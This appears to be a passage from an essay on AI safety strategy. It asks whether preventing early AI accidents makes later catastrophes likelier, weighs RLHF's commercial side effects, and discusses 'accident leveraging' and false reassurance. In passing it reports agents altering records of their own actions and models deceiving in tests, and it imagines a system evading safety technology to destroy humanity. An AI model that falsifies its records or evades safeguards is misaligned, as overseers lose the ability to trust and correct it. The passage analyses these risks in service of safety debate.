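- A worse first failure might teach people more, just as a broken ankle might teach the climber more than a bruise. The philosophers reply that if safety measures make each climb end worse, they do so on the later climbs too, and people may not learn fast enough to keep up.
- The benefits of AI might outweigh even a final disaster. The philosophers consider this a gamble, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.
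- The final disaster might come whatever anyone does, in which case people should at least prevent the smaller ones. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack bigger, but of course you should save it.

The philosophers accept that the village should be saved. They reply that nobody can be sure of a final AI disaster, since a superintelligence might ignore people the way people mostly ignore ants. Preventing early accidents could also make the disaster come sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts money, which speeds up development.

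Mitigators accept that AI will fail and want to limit the damage, like putting a net under a climber. The philosophers reply that repairing damage is usually harder than causing it, and that some damage, such as death, is irreparable. Mitigation can also change when failures happen, which can increase the expected damage even if the average date stays the same. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage, while a failure that is equally likely in year 1 or year 9 does 41 on average. The philosophers concede that some measures might be worth having even if they help the climber get higher, such as handles on the rock to grab during a fall.

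### What the argument depends on

The argument can hold without the premise that failure is certain, which looks like its weakest. Suppose the safety measure in the example has some chance of preventing failure altogether, and otherwise works as in the table. That chance would have to reach 87% before the measure lowered the expected number of deaths.

The argument depends on its second premise, that an early failure prevents a later one. This is obvious in the climber's case, since a person with broken bones stops climbing. But AI developers might carry on after a level 1 failure and reach a level 3 failure anyway. Preventing the first failure would then simply save 10,000 lives, as in the case of the village.

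Nobody has seen how developers would respond to a failure that killed 10,000 people. After smaller failures, they have mostly made repairs and continued, as OpenAI did after Adam Raine's death and the attack on Hugging Face. A disaster might well provoke a stronger reaction, but the argument holds only if that reaction lasts and is strong enough to prevent the later failure.

The argument also has little force against pausing or halting AI development, the measure that many people who fear extinction want most. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, one reader objected that this is the central proposal, which is more like asking the climber to come down.

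Other safety work may have lasting benefits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI development on the assumption that safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, which lowers the danger at every later level of capability. A pause in capability research then gives safety research time to catch up. Delay also adds risk in this model, because hazards add up over time, so whether a pause helps depends on which effect is larger. The lasting value of safety knowledge is an assumption of the model, and it would not hold for safety methods that stop working on stronger systems.

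### Safety work that makes products easier to sell

Safety work on present products might lead to more powerful AI, most obviously by helping companies sell those products. The usual example is training on human ratings. Christiano and others developed it as a step towards alignment, but it also helped turn language models into products that companies could sell.

Christiano defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the discussion that followed, a critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to this training, because it was the only substantial difference from the earlier GPT-3. The critic also doubted that anyone else would soon have done the same, since the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up such training was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Another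 commenter said that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been their tendency to say controversial things, which the training made much easier to control.

Christiano still stands behind the work and wasn't persuaded by the arguments against it, but he thinks such research is good only if it addresses real alignment problems. ChatGPT's success also has other explanations. Companies could have made a fairly useful assistant by training a model on examples of good answers, without any ratings. Similar models were available to programmers before ChatGPT, but they attracted far less attention until OpenAI gave one a simple chat window. So training on ratings probably brought the boom forward somewhat, but it's hard to say by how much.

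*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that computing power spent on safety can't also serve customers or advance the frontier. This slows a company down, but higher sales could make up for it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that a company at full speed devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety. If the company raised the safety share to 10% by taking from capability research, that research would shrink by a tenth. But if the safer product sold well enough to pay for 20% more computing power overall, capability research would end up 8% larger than before. About 11% more computing power would be enough to keep capability research at its original size.

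This gives safety researchers a reason to prefer work that companies wouldn't pay for anyway. A company will try to stop its chatbot from insulting customers even if no one outside asks it to. An outside researcher who helps with that probably adds little to safety or to the speed of development. Better reporting of failures is unlikely to increase sales, so it speeds up development less.

### Clean records and false reassurance

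Preventing accidents could also remove the warnings that would make people act. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody intervenes and companies keep building more powerful systems. In 2040 one of these systems gets past the old technology and destroys humanity. Without the technology, people would have lost a city in 2030 but might then have banned further development.

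They call this a hidden cost of accident prevention, and they want some safety work to go into "accident leveraging", which means raising the chance that an accident leads to a ban. They also suggest that people who take this seriously may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay after an accident to laws that require a licence before release, because licensing is more likely to prevent accidents.

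It is very hard to estimate how many lives might be lost later because an accident was prevented now. Suppose an accident would kill 100,000 people, and a ban would remove a 5% risk of extinction. If the accident made a ban 1 percentage point more likely, the accident would save 4 million of the 8 billion people alive, on average. If it made a ban only 0.01 percentage points more likely, it would save 40,000, fewer than it killed. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and it would be reckless to let 100,000 people die based on a guess.

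Vredenburgh also argues that it is wrong for a regulator to leave AI unsafe in the hope that an accident will win support for a ban, because this uses the victims as a mere means to help other people. The accident would also have to be bad enough to cause a ban but not bad enough to threaten humanity, and nobody can arrange that. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They only want people to be ready to act when one happens. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't fit very well with their suggestion about weaker licensing.

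There is some evidence that people are reassured when disasters haven't happened. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that 60 years without recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) or strategic misalignment should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. Within a year, Amodei was describing AI that helps build its successors, and agents at OpenAI had altered records of their own actions. The paper relied on the absence of warning signs rather than a product's good record, but a regulator could be wrongly reassured by either.

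It isn't clear that regulators have mistaken a good record on present harms for evidence that catastrophe is unlikely. Legislators in California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk before any AI catastrophe. The lawsuits over ChatGPT also show that its record isn't clean enough to reassure anyone much. The risk of this mistake would be greater if a company had solved nearly all its visible problems and then asked regulators to leave it alone.

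The story of 2030 also leaves out that somebody would know the system had tried to destroy a city, or at least that it could have. If the company had to report this, the failed attempt could serve as the warning without anyone dying. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, yet it served as a warning to Amodei. But California's reporting rule doesn't cover deception in tests designed to provoke it, so the public might never hear about some of the most useful warnings.
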